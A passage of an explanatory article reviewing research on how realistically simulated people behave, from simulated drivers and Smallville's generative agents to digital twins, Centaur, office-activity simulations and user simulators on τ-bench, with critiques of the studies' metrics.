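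A higher realism score also doesn't guarantee safer simulated drivers. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a version of SMART scored 0.755, while drivers trained by self-play with some human recordings scored 0.725. But SMART's drivers collided more often and completed their tasks less often. Which drivers make better training partners would depend on whether the extra collisions resemble human mistakes or are just failures of the model.

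Developers can also produce reckless drivers deliberately. AutoWorld steered one simulated driver towards the self-driving car, producing the intended crash in 42% of cases and other collisions in 7%. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* gives each road user adjustable settings for safety, speed, acceleration and staying on the road. In an early version, the setting meant to moderate speed made 76% of the road users it controlled stop almost completely. A later version kept 95% of the recorded speed.

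Such drivers are useful for finding weaknesses in a driving policy. Developers can't use them to estimate how often the policy would crash on real roads unless they also know how often real people drive that way.

### From Grand Theft Auto to the Waymo World Model

Most of these models represent a road user as a box moving across a map. A real car must first recognise people in camera images, and game graphics once offered a convenient source of training images. In *Playing for Data* (2016), Stephan Richter and colleagues captured about 25,000 frames from Grand Theft Auto V, a crime game set in a fictional version of Los Angeles, and labelled each pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. A vision network trained on these frames and a third of a real street-image dataset outperformed one trained on the full real dataset alone. For this purpose, the game's pedestrians had to look like people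 but didn't have to behave like them.

The Waymo World Model, which Waymo announced in February 2026, generates both the images and the events. It adapts Genie 3, which learned from a vast range of video and can therefore depict things that Waymo's cars have never encountered. Waymo trained it further to produce camera images and matching lidar data, the distance measurements that its cars make with lasers.

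Engineers can control a scene by describing it in words, for example to change the weather, or by rearranging the road layout, traffic signals and other road users. They can also change how the self-driving car moves, to see what might have happened if it had gone ahead instead of yielding. The model can turn ordinary dashcam video into a scene as Waymo's sensors would record it.

Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, a street on fire, and a lion. Others show a car going the wrong way, a reckless driver leaving the road, and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex.

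Waymo's announcement includes no measurement of how closely the people in these scenes behave like real ones. A realistic image of a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume can test whether the car recognises the figure as a person, but it doesn't show whether a real pedestrian would wait for the car to pass. Engineers can specify how other road users behave, in which case the realism depends on their choices. Waymo says longer scenes, such as two drivers negotiating a narrow lane, are harder to generate at a stable quality, and it has built a more efficient version of the model for them.

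*Evaluating Video Models as Simulators of Multi-Person Pedestrian Trajectories* (2025), an independent study of other video generators, found that pedestrians often merged or vanished and that the models had trouble showing separate individuals in large crowds. These findings give some reason for caution, but the study predates Waymo's announcement, and Waymo's additional training may have reduced such errors.

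### Comparing simulation with the road

The boldest claims about realism come from the companies. According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), the self-driving company Waabi gives its simulator a realism score of 99.7%. Waabi's founder, Raquel Urtasun, says the score reflects how similarly a robotaxi drives in simulation and in reality, which Waabi measures with its own method of paired tests. Waymo, citing internal benchmarks, says its world model is the most realistic to date.

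A critic quoted by Axios asks, "Where's the ground truth?" Waymo points to its safety record, including its own peer-reviewed finding that its cars had ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 127 million miles. This record is evidence about the cars' safety, but it does not show how much of that safety comes from simulation or whether the simulated people are realistic.

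Waabi makes a good case for paired tests, in which the same situation occurs in simulation and on the road. A car might brake hard equally often in both but for different reasons, such as imaginary pedestrians in simulation and scraps of tyre on the road. Comparing only how often it brakes hard would miss this difference.

Some studies have compared the same driving events in simulation and on the road. *Sim2Val* (2025) took events from road tests of a self-driving car, including intersections, bends and stops. The simulator replayed the first two seconds of each event, then let the driving policy continue for eight. The study found a high correlation between simulation and road on measures such as how well the car kept to its lane and its final distance from the nearest road user.

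The study uses many cheap simulated tests to make estimates from a few road tests more precise, and correlation is enough for that. Correlation does not guarantee realism, though. If every simulated pedestrian kept exactly half a metre further from the car than the real one did, the correlation would be perfect, but the simulation would make the car look safer than it is.

*Cam2Sim* (2026) compares one driving system's performance on a real road, in an ordinary simulator and in a simulator with images rendered from a reconstruction of the real scene. The system completed every run with the reconstructed images and none in the ordinary simulator, and the reconstructed images also kept it closer to the path it took on the real road. These preliminary results concern the images the car receives. To test the simulated people, Cornelisse recommends measuring how road users coordinate, such as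 which gaps in traffic they accept and when they yield, and comparing the results with real behaviour.

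## Smallville and the step from believable characters to models of actual people

A simulated neighbour has to behave plausibly for whole days, rather than the eight seconds required of a simulated driver in the Waymo challenge, and has to hold conversations and remember them. Game developers have mostly written such characters by hand, with a rule for each situation they expected. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to produce the behaviour instead.

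The researchers built Smallville, a town in the style of the life-simulation game The Sims, and populated it with 25 characters. Each character starts as a paragraph of text. John Lin's paragraph describes him as a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves his family, likes to help his customers and discusses local politics with a colleague. The program splits the paragraph into statements and stores them as his first memories.

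At each step, the model (GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model) writes a sentence describing the character's current action. Software turns the sentence into movement on the map and updates nearby objects, for example changing a coffee machine from "off" to "brewing coffee". The software also describes the character's surroundings to the model. When two characters meet, the model writes their conversation line by line, drawing on each one's memories of the other.

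### How the characters remember and plan

A language model can take in only so much text at once, and when the researchers summarised everything a character had experienced, the answers became vague. The program therefore keeps every observation as a dated sentence and retrieves only the sentences with the highest scores, where

*score* = *recency* + *importance* + *relevance*.

The program calculates recency as 0.995 to the power *h*, where *h* is the number of game hours since it last retrieved the memory. For importance, the language model rates each new memory from 1 to 10. It gave cleaning a room a 2 and asking someone out an 8. For relevance, the program converts the memory and the current situation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures how closely the lists point in the same direction. It then rescales each of the three scores so that the lowest among the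 character's memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

Suppose Isabella, who works at the café, has only three memories, and someone asks who is helping with her Valentine's Day party. The table shows each value before and after rescaling (the numbers are invented).

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refrigerator is empty (1 hour ago) | 0.995 → 1.00 | 2 → 0.00 | 0.20 → 0.00 | 1.00 |
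| Maria agreed to help decorate (24 hours ago) | 0.887 → 0.39 | 5 → 0.50 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 1.89 |
| Sam is running for mayor (40 hours ago) | 0.818 → 0.00 | 8 → 1.00 | 0.35 → 0.25 | 1.25 |

If there is room for only one memory, the program retrieves Maria's promise. The original recency value takes about 138 hours to halve, but rescaling stretches even small differences across the whole range. Retrieving a memory also makes it recent again, so a subject that has come up lately is more likely to come up again.

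Characters with only observations to draw on made shallow choices. When a user asked Klaus, a student, whom he would most like to spend an hour with, the model chose the dormitory neighbour he passed most often. Park and colleagues therefore added reflection. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the model reads the latest 100 memories and proposes three questions about them. The program retrieves memories relevant to each question, and the model draws conclusions from them, for example that Klaus is dedicated to his research. These conclusions are also stored as memories, so later reflections can build on them. With reflection, Klaus chose Maria, who was also busy with research.

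Planning keeps a character's day coherent. Without it, the model had Klaus eat lunch at noon, at 12:30 and again at one, because lunch was plausible each time. To make a plan, the model outlines the day in five to eight parts, then divides these into hours and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. If something unexpected happens, the model decides whether the character should react, and if so it rewrites the rest of the plan.

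### What the judges rated

To test these parts, Park and colleagues interviewed the characters after two days of game time. They asked about the characters' lives, memories and plans, and about imaginary situations such as a burning breakfast. They also generated answers with some parts switched off, and paid people to watch a character's life and write answers in its voice. One hundred judges each watched a replay of one character's life and ranked the answers from most to least believable. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for ranking video game players.

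| Source of the answers | Believability rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Paid human writers | 22.95 |
| No memory, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the human writers and the system with everything switched off. This is good evidence that each part makes the characters more believable. The paper gives the difference between the best and worst systems as eight standard deviations, but these standard deviations measure uncertainty in the ratings, not how much the judges disagreed.

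Believability differs from accuracy. The judges could read a character's memories and notice an answer that contradicted them, but there was no real John Lin whose answers the researchers could compare with the generated ones. The human writers' low rating also shows that an answer written by a person can seem less believable than a generated one, though Park and colleagues did not intend these writers to represent the best that people can do.

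The researchers also measured how news spread through the town. At the start, only Isabella knew about her party and only Sam knew he was running for mayor. Two days later, 13 of the 25 characters knew about the party and eight knew about Sam's candidacy, and the researchers traced each case to a conversation in the character's memory. Five of the 12 characters who had heard about the party came. Of the other seven, three said they had conflicting plans, and four said they were interested but had never planned to go. The study did not measure how many of 12 real neighbours would have come, so it can't show whether this turnout is as lifelike as it sounds.

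Some of the mistakes would matter to an agent in training. Characters walked into shops after closing time and into an occupied one-person bathroom. They were also too polite and cooperative, which Park and colleagues attribute to the training that makes language models follow instructions. Isabella rarely rejected suggestions for her party, such as a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. She later said she was very interested in literature. An agent that practised with neighbours like her would have little experience of being refused.

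### Comparing a model with its own person

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) replaced invented characters with models of 1,052 American adults. Joon Sung Park led both this project and Smallville. An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours, following an existing script about people's lives and views and adding its own follow-up questions. Participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and took a personality test. They also played economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

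To simulate a participant, the researchers gave a language model the interview transcript and asked it to answer as that person. They compared its answers with the participant's first answers. They removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions, so the model could not simply repeat what the participant had told the interviewer.

People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers used each person's consistency over the two weeks as a benchmark:

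*normalised accuracy* = *share of answers the model matched* / *share of answers the person repeated*.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites the best-known result from the 2024 version, that the interview-based models predicted participants' answers on the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as participants repeated their own. This is a normalised accuracy, so if someone repeats 80% of their answers, a model that scores 85% has matched 68% of that person's answers.

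The 2024 simulations used GPT-4o. In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues repeated the main analyses with Claude Opus 5.5 and added further comparisons. The last column below shows each average divided by the participants' average consistency.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers matched | Share of human consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
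| Age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer, which uses no information about the individual, therefore scores 75% on this scale. The interview closes half the gap between that baseline and matching people as well as they match themselves. This is a much larger improvement than demographic facts provide, but a score of 85% or 87% makes the match seem closer than it is.

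Normalised accuracy can exceed 100%. Suppose someone answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" otherwise, at random. Two of their answers will agree 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 80/68, or 118%. Human consistency is a useful benchmark, but a model could exceed it without being a perfect copy of the person.

With 80% of the interview transcript removed at random, the models still matched 67.1% of the survey answers. The interviews contain explicit answers to about one in ten of the scored questions and a basis for inferring about four in ten more. For example, a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor.

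### Where the richer models still fail

The economic games are a better guide to how people act when their choices have consequences. In one, a participant decides how much money to share with a stranger. In another, each player decides how much to contribute to a common fund. The researchers put all choices on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average error. Models with only demographic facts were off by 0.27, and those with both the interview and survey answers by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. So the two-hour interview helped the models predict what people said about themselves, but it didn't improve predictions of their choices in the games.

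The simulated population was also less varied than the real one. The spread of its survey answers was 70% of the real spread when the models had only demographic facts, and 87% when they had interviews and surveys. In the richer models, people's attitudes were also too strongly correlated, with an average correlation between pairs of answers of 0.21, compared with 0.12 among the participants. An agent that trains with such a population would meet too few people with unusual views or unexpected combinations of views.

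In the five experiments, the models with both interviews and surveys were good at predicting which effects would be larger, but the effects they predicted were typically about five times too large. A company that used these predictions to decide how many people to recruit for a trial would recruit too few.

The revision also corrects errors in the earlier analysis. The first version reported a correlation of 0.98 between the interview-based models' effect sizes and the participants'. After correction, the GPT-4o figure was 0.68, with a wide confidence interval (−0.50 to 0.98) because there were only five experiments. Park and colleagues say the corrections did not materially change their results. That is fair for the survey findings, but the old figure made the evidence on experiments look much stronger than it was. Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, which sells simulations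 of human behaviour, though the study's design and data collection came earlier.

### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

Researchers call a model of a particular person a digital twin. In 2025, Olivier Toubia and colleagues released a dataset for building twins of more than 2,000 people from their answers to more than 500 questions. Tianyi Peng, Toubia and colleagues then used 19 new studies to compare twins with the people they represented. The correlation between twins' and people's answers averaged only about 0.2, and the twins matched individual answers no more often than models given just demographic facts.

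One likely reason for the difference from the 1,052-person study is how closely the new questions resembled the information in the prompt. Someone's views on one kind of abortion law are a good guide to their views on another, but a poor one to how they would respond to an unfamiliar product. Park and colleagues found some evidence of this in 100 of their participants. When GPT-4o had a participant's other survey answers, it correctly predicted 64.3% of the remaining ones. Without answers from the same block of questions, it predicted 60.2%, close to the 59.3% from always guessing the full sample's most common answer.

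Peng's team later reported that their twins lean towards stereotypes, differ too little from one another, represent some social groups better than others, show political bias and make overly rational choices. Park and colleagues tested their own models for the same problems.

Their demographic models had the second problem. They agreed 75% of the time with a generic model that had no information about the person, but only 61% of the time with the actual person. Models given interviews and surveys agreed with the generic model 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. These models also leaned less towards stereotypes and had smaller differences in accuracy between education and income groups. Neither kind of model showed much political bias. But the interviews and surveys did not make the models' choices in the economic games any less rational.

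These results suggest that better data can fix some of the distortions, at least for questions close to the information the model was given. They don't show that a twin will behave like the real person in new situations, and training usually involves many of them.

### The dispute over Centaur

Another approach is to train a language model directly on human behaviour. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues did this with Centaur, published in Nature in 2025. They fine-tuned Llama, Meta's open language model, on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments, written out as text. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed an experiment's story or structure.

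Critics dispute that this makes Centaur a model of human thinking. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall strings of digits far longer than people can normally remember. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to always give the same answer. A person would have followed the order, but Centaur's answers often still matched those participants had given under the original instructions. This suggests it had partly learned patterns in the recorded answers without working out the task from the instructions.

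The critics' tests matter even to someone who only wants a training partner for an agent and may not care whether Centaur explains how the mind works. An agent can give its partner instructions or requests that no experiment included. If the partner ignores them, the agent would learn the wrong lesson, even if the partner predicts ordinary experiments well.

Park and colleagues found a similar problem when they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on other participants' answers to the same questions it would be tested on. Given interviews and surveys, it matched 75.2% of survey answers, more than any other model they tested. It also had the lowest error in the economic games, at 0.24, but it achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer. Such a model would be poor practice for dealing with different people, even though it would be a good guide to the average person.

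Fine-tuning can still help predict the results of new experiments. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* cites SOCRATES, a model fine-tuned on individual responses to experiments. In studies it had not trained on, its distribution of answers was 26% closer to the human distribution than the answers of the model it started from. This is evidence about predicting groups of people, while the dispute over Centaur is also about why the predictions are right and when they will fail.

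### Simulated days in a real office

Surveys and short experiments can't show whether a simulated person has a realistic day. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) compared simulated office workers with real ones. Eleven cameras recorded a shared office for 43 hours over a working week. The researchers labelled each person's activity as using a computer, talking, eating, taking a break, using a phone or being out of the room. They analysed the five people who appeared most, each for about seven hours a day over roughly four days.

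They then built a simulated copy of the office, with characters that remember and plan much as those in Smallville do. Some had only a name and pronouns. Others also had a description by the real person, or examples of that person's actual days. For two more versions, the researchers calculated how often each person moved from one activity to another, what they tended to do at each time of day and how long each activity lasted. One version chose activities from these statistics alone, and the other combined the statistics with the language model's suggestions.

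The table compares four of the six versions. The second column shows how much each character's division of time between activities differed from the real person's, with 0 meaning no difference. The last column shows how much one person's days differed from each other.

| Source of behaviour | Difference in time use | Activity changes per day, compared with real people | Variation between days |
|---|---|---|---|
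| Name and pronouns | 0.21 | 13 fewer | 0.058 |
| Description by the real person | 0.24 | 11 fewer | 0.043 |
| Statistics alone | 0.01 | 38 more | 0.018 |
| Statistics and language model | 0.01 | 32 more | 0.026 |
| Real people | 0 | 27 changes | 0.097 |

The descriptions people wrote about themselves made little difference. The statistics made the characters' use of time almost exactly right, but they changed activity more than twice as often as real people, and their days were too similar. This may be because the statistics depended only on the current activity and the time of day. They didn't account for influences on a whole day, such as a deadline, which can keep a real person at the computer all afternoon and make Thursday unlike Wednesday.

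The close match in time use is also less impressive than it looks, because Cheng and colleagues calculated the statistics from the same recordings they used to score the characters. They present the study as a test of how well each method reproduces known behaviour, not how well it predicts behaviour on new days. They also caution against generalising the results, because the study covered only five people in one office.

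The simulations looked more accurate when results were averaged across the group than when each character was compared with its own person. A developer who checks only the group average could miss large errors in individual routines. These errors may matter especially for a home robot, which has to learn when one particular person eats, works and wants to be left alone.

As with recordings of pedestrians, the cameras captured what people did but not why, so a character that matched a person on every measure might still react differently from that person. Cheng and colleagues suggest combining such recordings with interviews, or with short questions during the day about what people intend to do.

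### Learning from players' records

Developers of online games can train simulated players on their real players' records instead of descriptions. In *Beyond Playtesting*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) did this for a shooting game in which players collect equipment and have to escape with it. They wanted to test changes to the game's economy before trying them on real players, because a badly chosen tax on trading, for example, can cause runaway inflation and drive players away.

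Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, was first taught the names of items in the game. It was then trained to predict a player's next action from that player's history, with reinforcement learning used to make it reason before choosing. The four possible actions were fight, buy, sell and go offline.

| Method | Next actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model without this training | 28.5% |
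| Trained model | 36.8% |
| Trained model with the player's profile | 38.7% |

Training clearly helped, but the model's low accuracy on individual choices is a serious weakness. Players chose to fight 42.4% of the time in the distribution of real actions that Zhang and colleagues report. If the test data have the same distribution, a program that always predicts a fight would be right more often than their best model, even though it would be useless as a simulated player because it would never buy anything.

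Zhang and colleagues also tested how their simulated players responded to the introduction of an official market. In the original game, players could at first exchange items only through informal deals, which often led to fraud, so the developer later added an official market. When the researchers added this market to the simulation, informal trading fell from 27.4% of actions to 1.5%. They conclude that the simulation faithfully reproduces the effect of the real change, but they give no figures for how much informal trading fell in the actual game. The direction is plausible because a safer official market would probably attract players, but a developer would need to check the size of the fall.

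They had a better test for another part of the system, which predicts who wins a match and how much they earn. They trained it on one season of the game and compared its predictions with the next season's results. A similar test of the simulated players would train them on records from before a change and compare their choices with what real players did afterwards.

### SimWorld

In *SIMWORLD*, Ren, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built a larger setting for agents that have to deal with other characters. SimWorld runs on Unreal Engine 5, a game engine that handles the graphics and physics. It can generate cities with roads, buildings, traffic and pedestrians, and comes with more than 100 hand-made scenes. An agent can control a human figure, a vehicle or a robot. If a language model gives an instruction such as "sit on the nearest chair", the software breaks it down into walking to the chair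 and sitting down.

The long-term aim is to develop agents that can earn a living or run a business in the real world. As a first demonstration, Ren and colleagues had language models run competing delivery services. The agents, which had different budgets and personalities, bid for orders, shared work and decided whether to buy equipment such as scooters.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 made the most money but behaved erratically, for example by spending everything on scooters they never used. Gemini 2.5 Flash earned less but was steadier. Agents described as conscientious focused on finishing deliveries, while those described as open to experience explored more and often lost money.

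The delivery results compare language models with each other. In describing the simulator and summarising these results, Ren and colleagues report no comparison between SimWorld's characters and real people. They rate its physical and social realism above Habitat 3.0's, but define realism as how closely a simulator follows real-world mechanics. The social mechanics include rules such as obeying traffic signals and keeping a polite distance from others. Such rules can make a street look orderly without reproducing how often real people break them.

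The personality results have the same limitation as Smallville. A conscientious agent that finishes its deliveries is behaving as described, but real conscientious couriers might bid differently or refuse a badly paid order. Ren and colleagues could test this by having people make the same bidding decisions with the same budgets. The same test would be useful for the simulated customers that developers use with language-model agents, because an agent that learns to bargain with unrealistic customers may learn to offer a price that no real person would accept.

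## Simulated customers for language-model agents

A company that wants a language model to handle refunds can't let it practise on thousands of real customers, so developers have a second language model play the customer. Researchers use this second model, called a user simulator, both to test agents and to train them. Much of the work comparing simulated customers with real people uses τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench"), a test that Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024. Longer tests, such as the simulated shop Vending-Bench, also have simulated customers.

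### How τ-bench works

τ-bench has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In each one, the simulated customer gets written instructions, for example to return an air purifier and take the refund through PayPal. The agent doesn't see these instructions. It has the company's policy, which here means a set of written rules for staff, and software tools for looking up and changing records in a database. The two exchange messages until the customer ends the conversation.

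A program then compares the database with the one that correct handling would have produced, and the agent fails if they differ. The agent's messages must also contain any information the task calls for, which the program checks by searching for the expected text (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, *Lost in Simulation*, 2026). Neither check depends on how pleasant the conversation was. The customer still affects the result, because an agent that never learns which order the customer means can't change the right record.

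### 451 people in the customer's place

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran all 165 tasks with people as the customers. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Three separate groups each covered every task once, producing 495 conversations. They then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks. The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

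To score the simulators, they created the User-Sim Index, which is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of these compare behaviour: the customer's style of communication, how much information they give and when, how they ask for or offer clarification, and how they react when things go wrong. Each covers several habits, such as saying "please" or sending a very short message. For each habit, the researchers compute a Dice score,

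*Dice* = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*),

where *M* is the simulator's rate and *H* is the rate among people. If people do something in 20% of cases and the simulator does it in 5%, the score is 100 × 2 × 5/25, or 40. A simulator that did it in 80% of cases would also score 40, so the score shows the size of a mismatch but not its direction. It also compares only averages. If a few real customers are furious and the rest are calm, a simulator whose customers are all mildly annoyed could still score well.

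The fifth score compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, find the difference between the two rates at each level, and average the differences, giving more weight to levels with more tasks. An average difference of 10 percentage points gives a score of 90. The sixth score measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings in a survey after the conversation.

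| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reactions | Outcomes | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 89.9 | 75.1 | 61.7 |
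| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 60.3 |

The first row compares the groups of participants with one another. Their score is 92.7 rather than 100 because groups of people also differ, which makes 92.7 a realistic target for a simulator. DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest, at 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating customers. For example, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, well above the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro.

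Claude 3.7 Sonnet's style was far from human, but the agent's success rates with it differed from the rates with people by about as much as the rates differed between groups of participants. A developer who only wants to know how often an agent will succeed might reasonably prefer it to DeepSeek-V3.1, which has a much higher index. The index gives all six scores equal weight, and Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting them separately.

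### The habits that go missing

Real customers used three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for customers simulated by GPT-4o, which gives a Dice similarity score of about 7 out of 100. The simulated customers were polite in 49% of their messages, compared with 15% for real customers.

People also give information a little at a time. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number, one participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". The agent couldn't find the account and had to ask again, and the participant later couldn't say which order was the right one. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered the same request in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns, while the participant took eight.

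When an agent makes a mistake, people are more likely than a customer simulated by GPT-4o to complain or repeat themselves. In an airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong booking, and the participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologised and asked for help finding the right booking, but also told the agent to add three bags to the wrong one. It suggested a different approach in 19% of its messages, more than twice as often as people did. It expressed uncertainty twice as often as people, even when its instructions were clear.

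Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers give agents an "easy mode". The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer than with people.

The real gap may be larger. The participants were playing a part with no money of their own at stake, so they had less reason to get angry than a customer whose flight had been cancelled. The researchers also used a language model to remove conversations in which participants had not followed instructions or made a reasonable effort. This is sensible quality control, but like excluding uncooperative players from the Overcooked study, it may remove some of the awkward behaviour that a deployed agent has to handle.

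### What customers think of the result

A user simulator can also fill in the customer's survey. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the conversations that people had already rated. On a three-point scale for how human the agent seemed, GPT-5.1's ratings averaged 1.11 points higher than people's. It also gave much higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again. But its ratings for whether the agent had completed the task were slightly lower, so a developer can't correct the ratings by subtracting the same amount from all of them.

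People often disagreed with τ-bench's own scoring too. They considered the agent successful in 71% of the conversations that τ-bench had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had marked as successes. The researchers take this as evidence that the database check misses much of what customers care about. The check clearly doesn't measure the quality of the conversation. But some of the disagreement could reflect mistakes that the check caught and the customer didn't, because a customer can't see the database and may leave satisfied after the agent has changed the wrong order. Earlier audits had also found errors in some of τ-bench's tasks and expected results, which would add to the disagreement.

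### Whether simulation flatters the agent

Seshadri and colleagues ran a similar comparison in the online shop, with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They used GPT-4o as the agent and recruited about 40 people for most groups. Each participant completed four tasks from a set of 18.

The same agent's success rate across all 115 shop tasks depended on which model simulated the customer, ranging from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A difference of nearly 9 points could change which of two competing agents appears better if their developers tested them with different simulators.

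To compare simulated customers with people, the researchers sorted tasks by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with GPT-4o as the customer, and picked three tasks at each level from 0% to 100%. On the hardest tasks, the agent had failed every time with the simulated customer but succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Simulation made the agent look worse on the hardest tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

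This result and the finding that simulated customers make the test easier can both be true of the same benchmark, though they seem to conflict. If most tasks are ones the agent usually completes, overestimates on those tasks will outweigh underestimates on the few hardest ones. Zhou and colleagues used every task, while Seshadri's team deliberately included as many very hard tasks as easy ones. The two studies also used different agents, and a stronger agent might benefit more from a customer who supplies complete information.

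The underestimate on the hardest tasks may also be partly due to how the researchers chose them. A task with a true success rate of 30% will fail five times in a row about one time in six. Some tasks in the 0% group were probably easier than they looked, so the group's success rate would have risen in a second set of runs even with the same simulated customer. Chance explains the drop from 60% to 39.0% less well. The agent averaged 67.8% across all the shop tasks, so repeating those runs should, if anything, have raised the success rate.

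The errors were larger for some groups. In the United States, the researchers compared White participants who spoke Standard American English with Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary.

| American participants | Agent's success rate | Average error of the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
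| African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

The average success rate with the simulated customer was 50% because of how the researchers chose the tasks. That is almost exactly the first group's rate and more than 10 points above the second's. Even for the first group, the last column isn't close to zero, because the average hides errors in both directions that cancel out. The difference in success between the two groups remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. It grew to nearly 19 points among people aged 55 and over, though only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. Dialect and race went together in the recruitment, so the study can't show how much of the difference comes from the way people wrote.

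Among participants aged 18 to 34, success rates did not differ significantly between countries. But the simulation's average error was 18.9 points for Indian participants, as high as for young speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 13.0 points for young speakers of Standard American English. A company that tested its agent only on simulated customers would have no warning that the agent served some customers worse.

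The reasons for failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and decided who was responsible for each failure. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. People more often misunderstood or left out part of what they were supposed to request. A developer who relied on the simulated failures would focus on fixing the agent's actions, when helping it deal with confused customers might do more good.

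### Short answers to a robot's questions

Unrealistic replies don't always change the outcome. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable*, Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to control a household robot that fetches and moves objects. The user's instructions are deliberately vague, so the agent may find three remote controls on a table and have to ask which one the user wants. During training, Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the user.

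The researchers then gave the trained agent 50 tasks in the simulated home, once with Gemini as the user and once with a real person.

| User | Average length of reply | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.2 words | 29 of 50 |
| Real person | 4.3 words | 27 of 50 |

The agent did about equally well with the person, even though it had learned from replies seven times as long. This is probably because its questions have short answers. If there are three remote controls and only one is black, the agent needs only "the black one", not another 27 words. A customer in τ-bench may have to give a name, an order number, a reason and a preferred refund, and a short reply will leave some of these out.

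The few extra failures support this explanation, because Mi and colleagues report that they happened mainly when the person's reply didn't fully distinguish the right object from similar ones. Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a real difference of 10 points or more, but this is still good evidence that the length of a simulated user's replies matters less than whether they contain the information the agent needs.

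### How simulated users react to disagreement

Simulated customers also have to respond when an agent refuses a request or tells them they are wrong. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) studies this using WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. It takes conversations in which the assistant clearly challenged or agreed with a user's claim, and compares the user's next message with one that a language model writes from the same conversation up to that point. Another language model judges whether each message pushes back, either by disputing the assistant's reply or by insisting on the original claim.

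| Source of the next message | Pushed back after a challenge | Pushed back after agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

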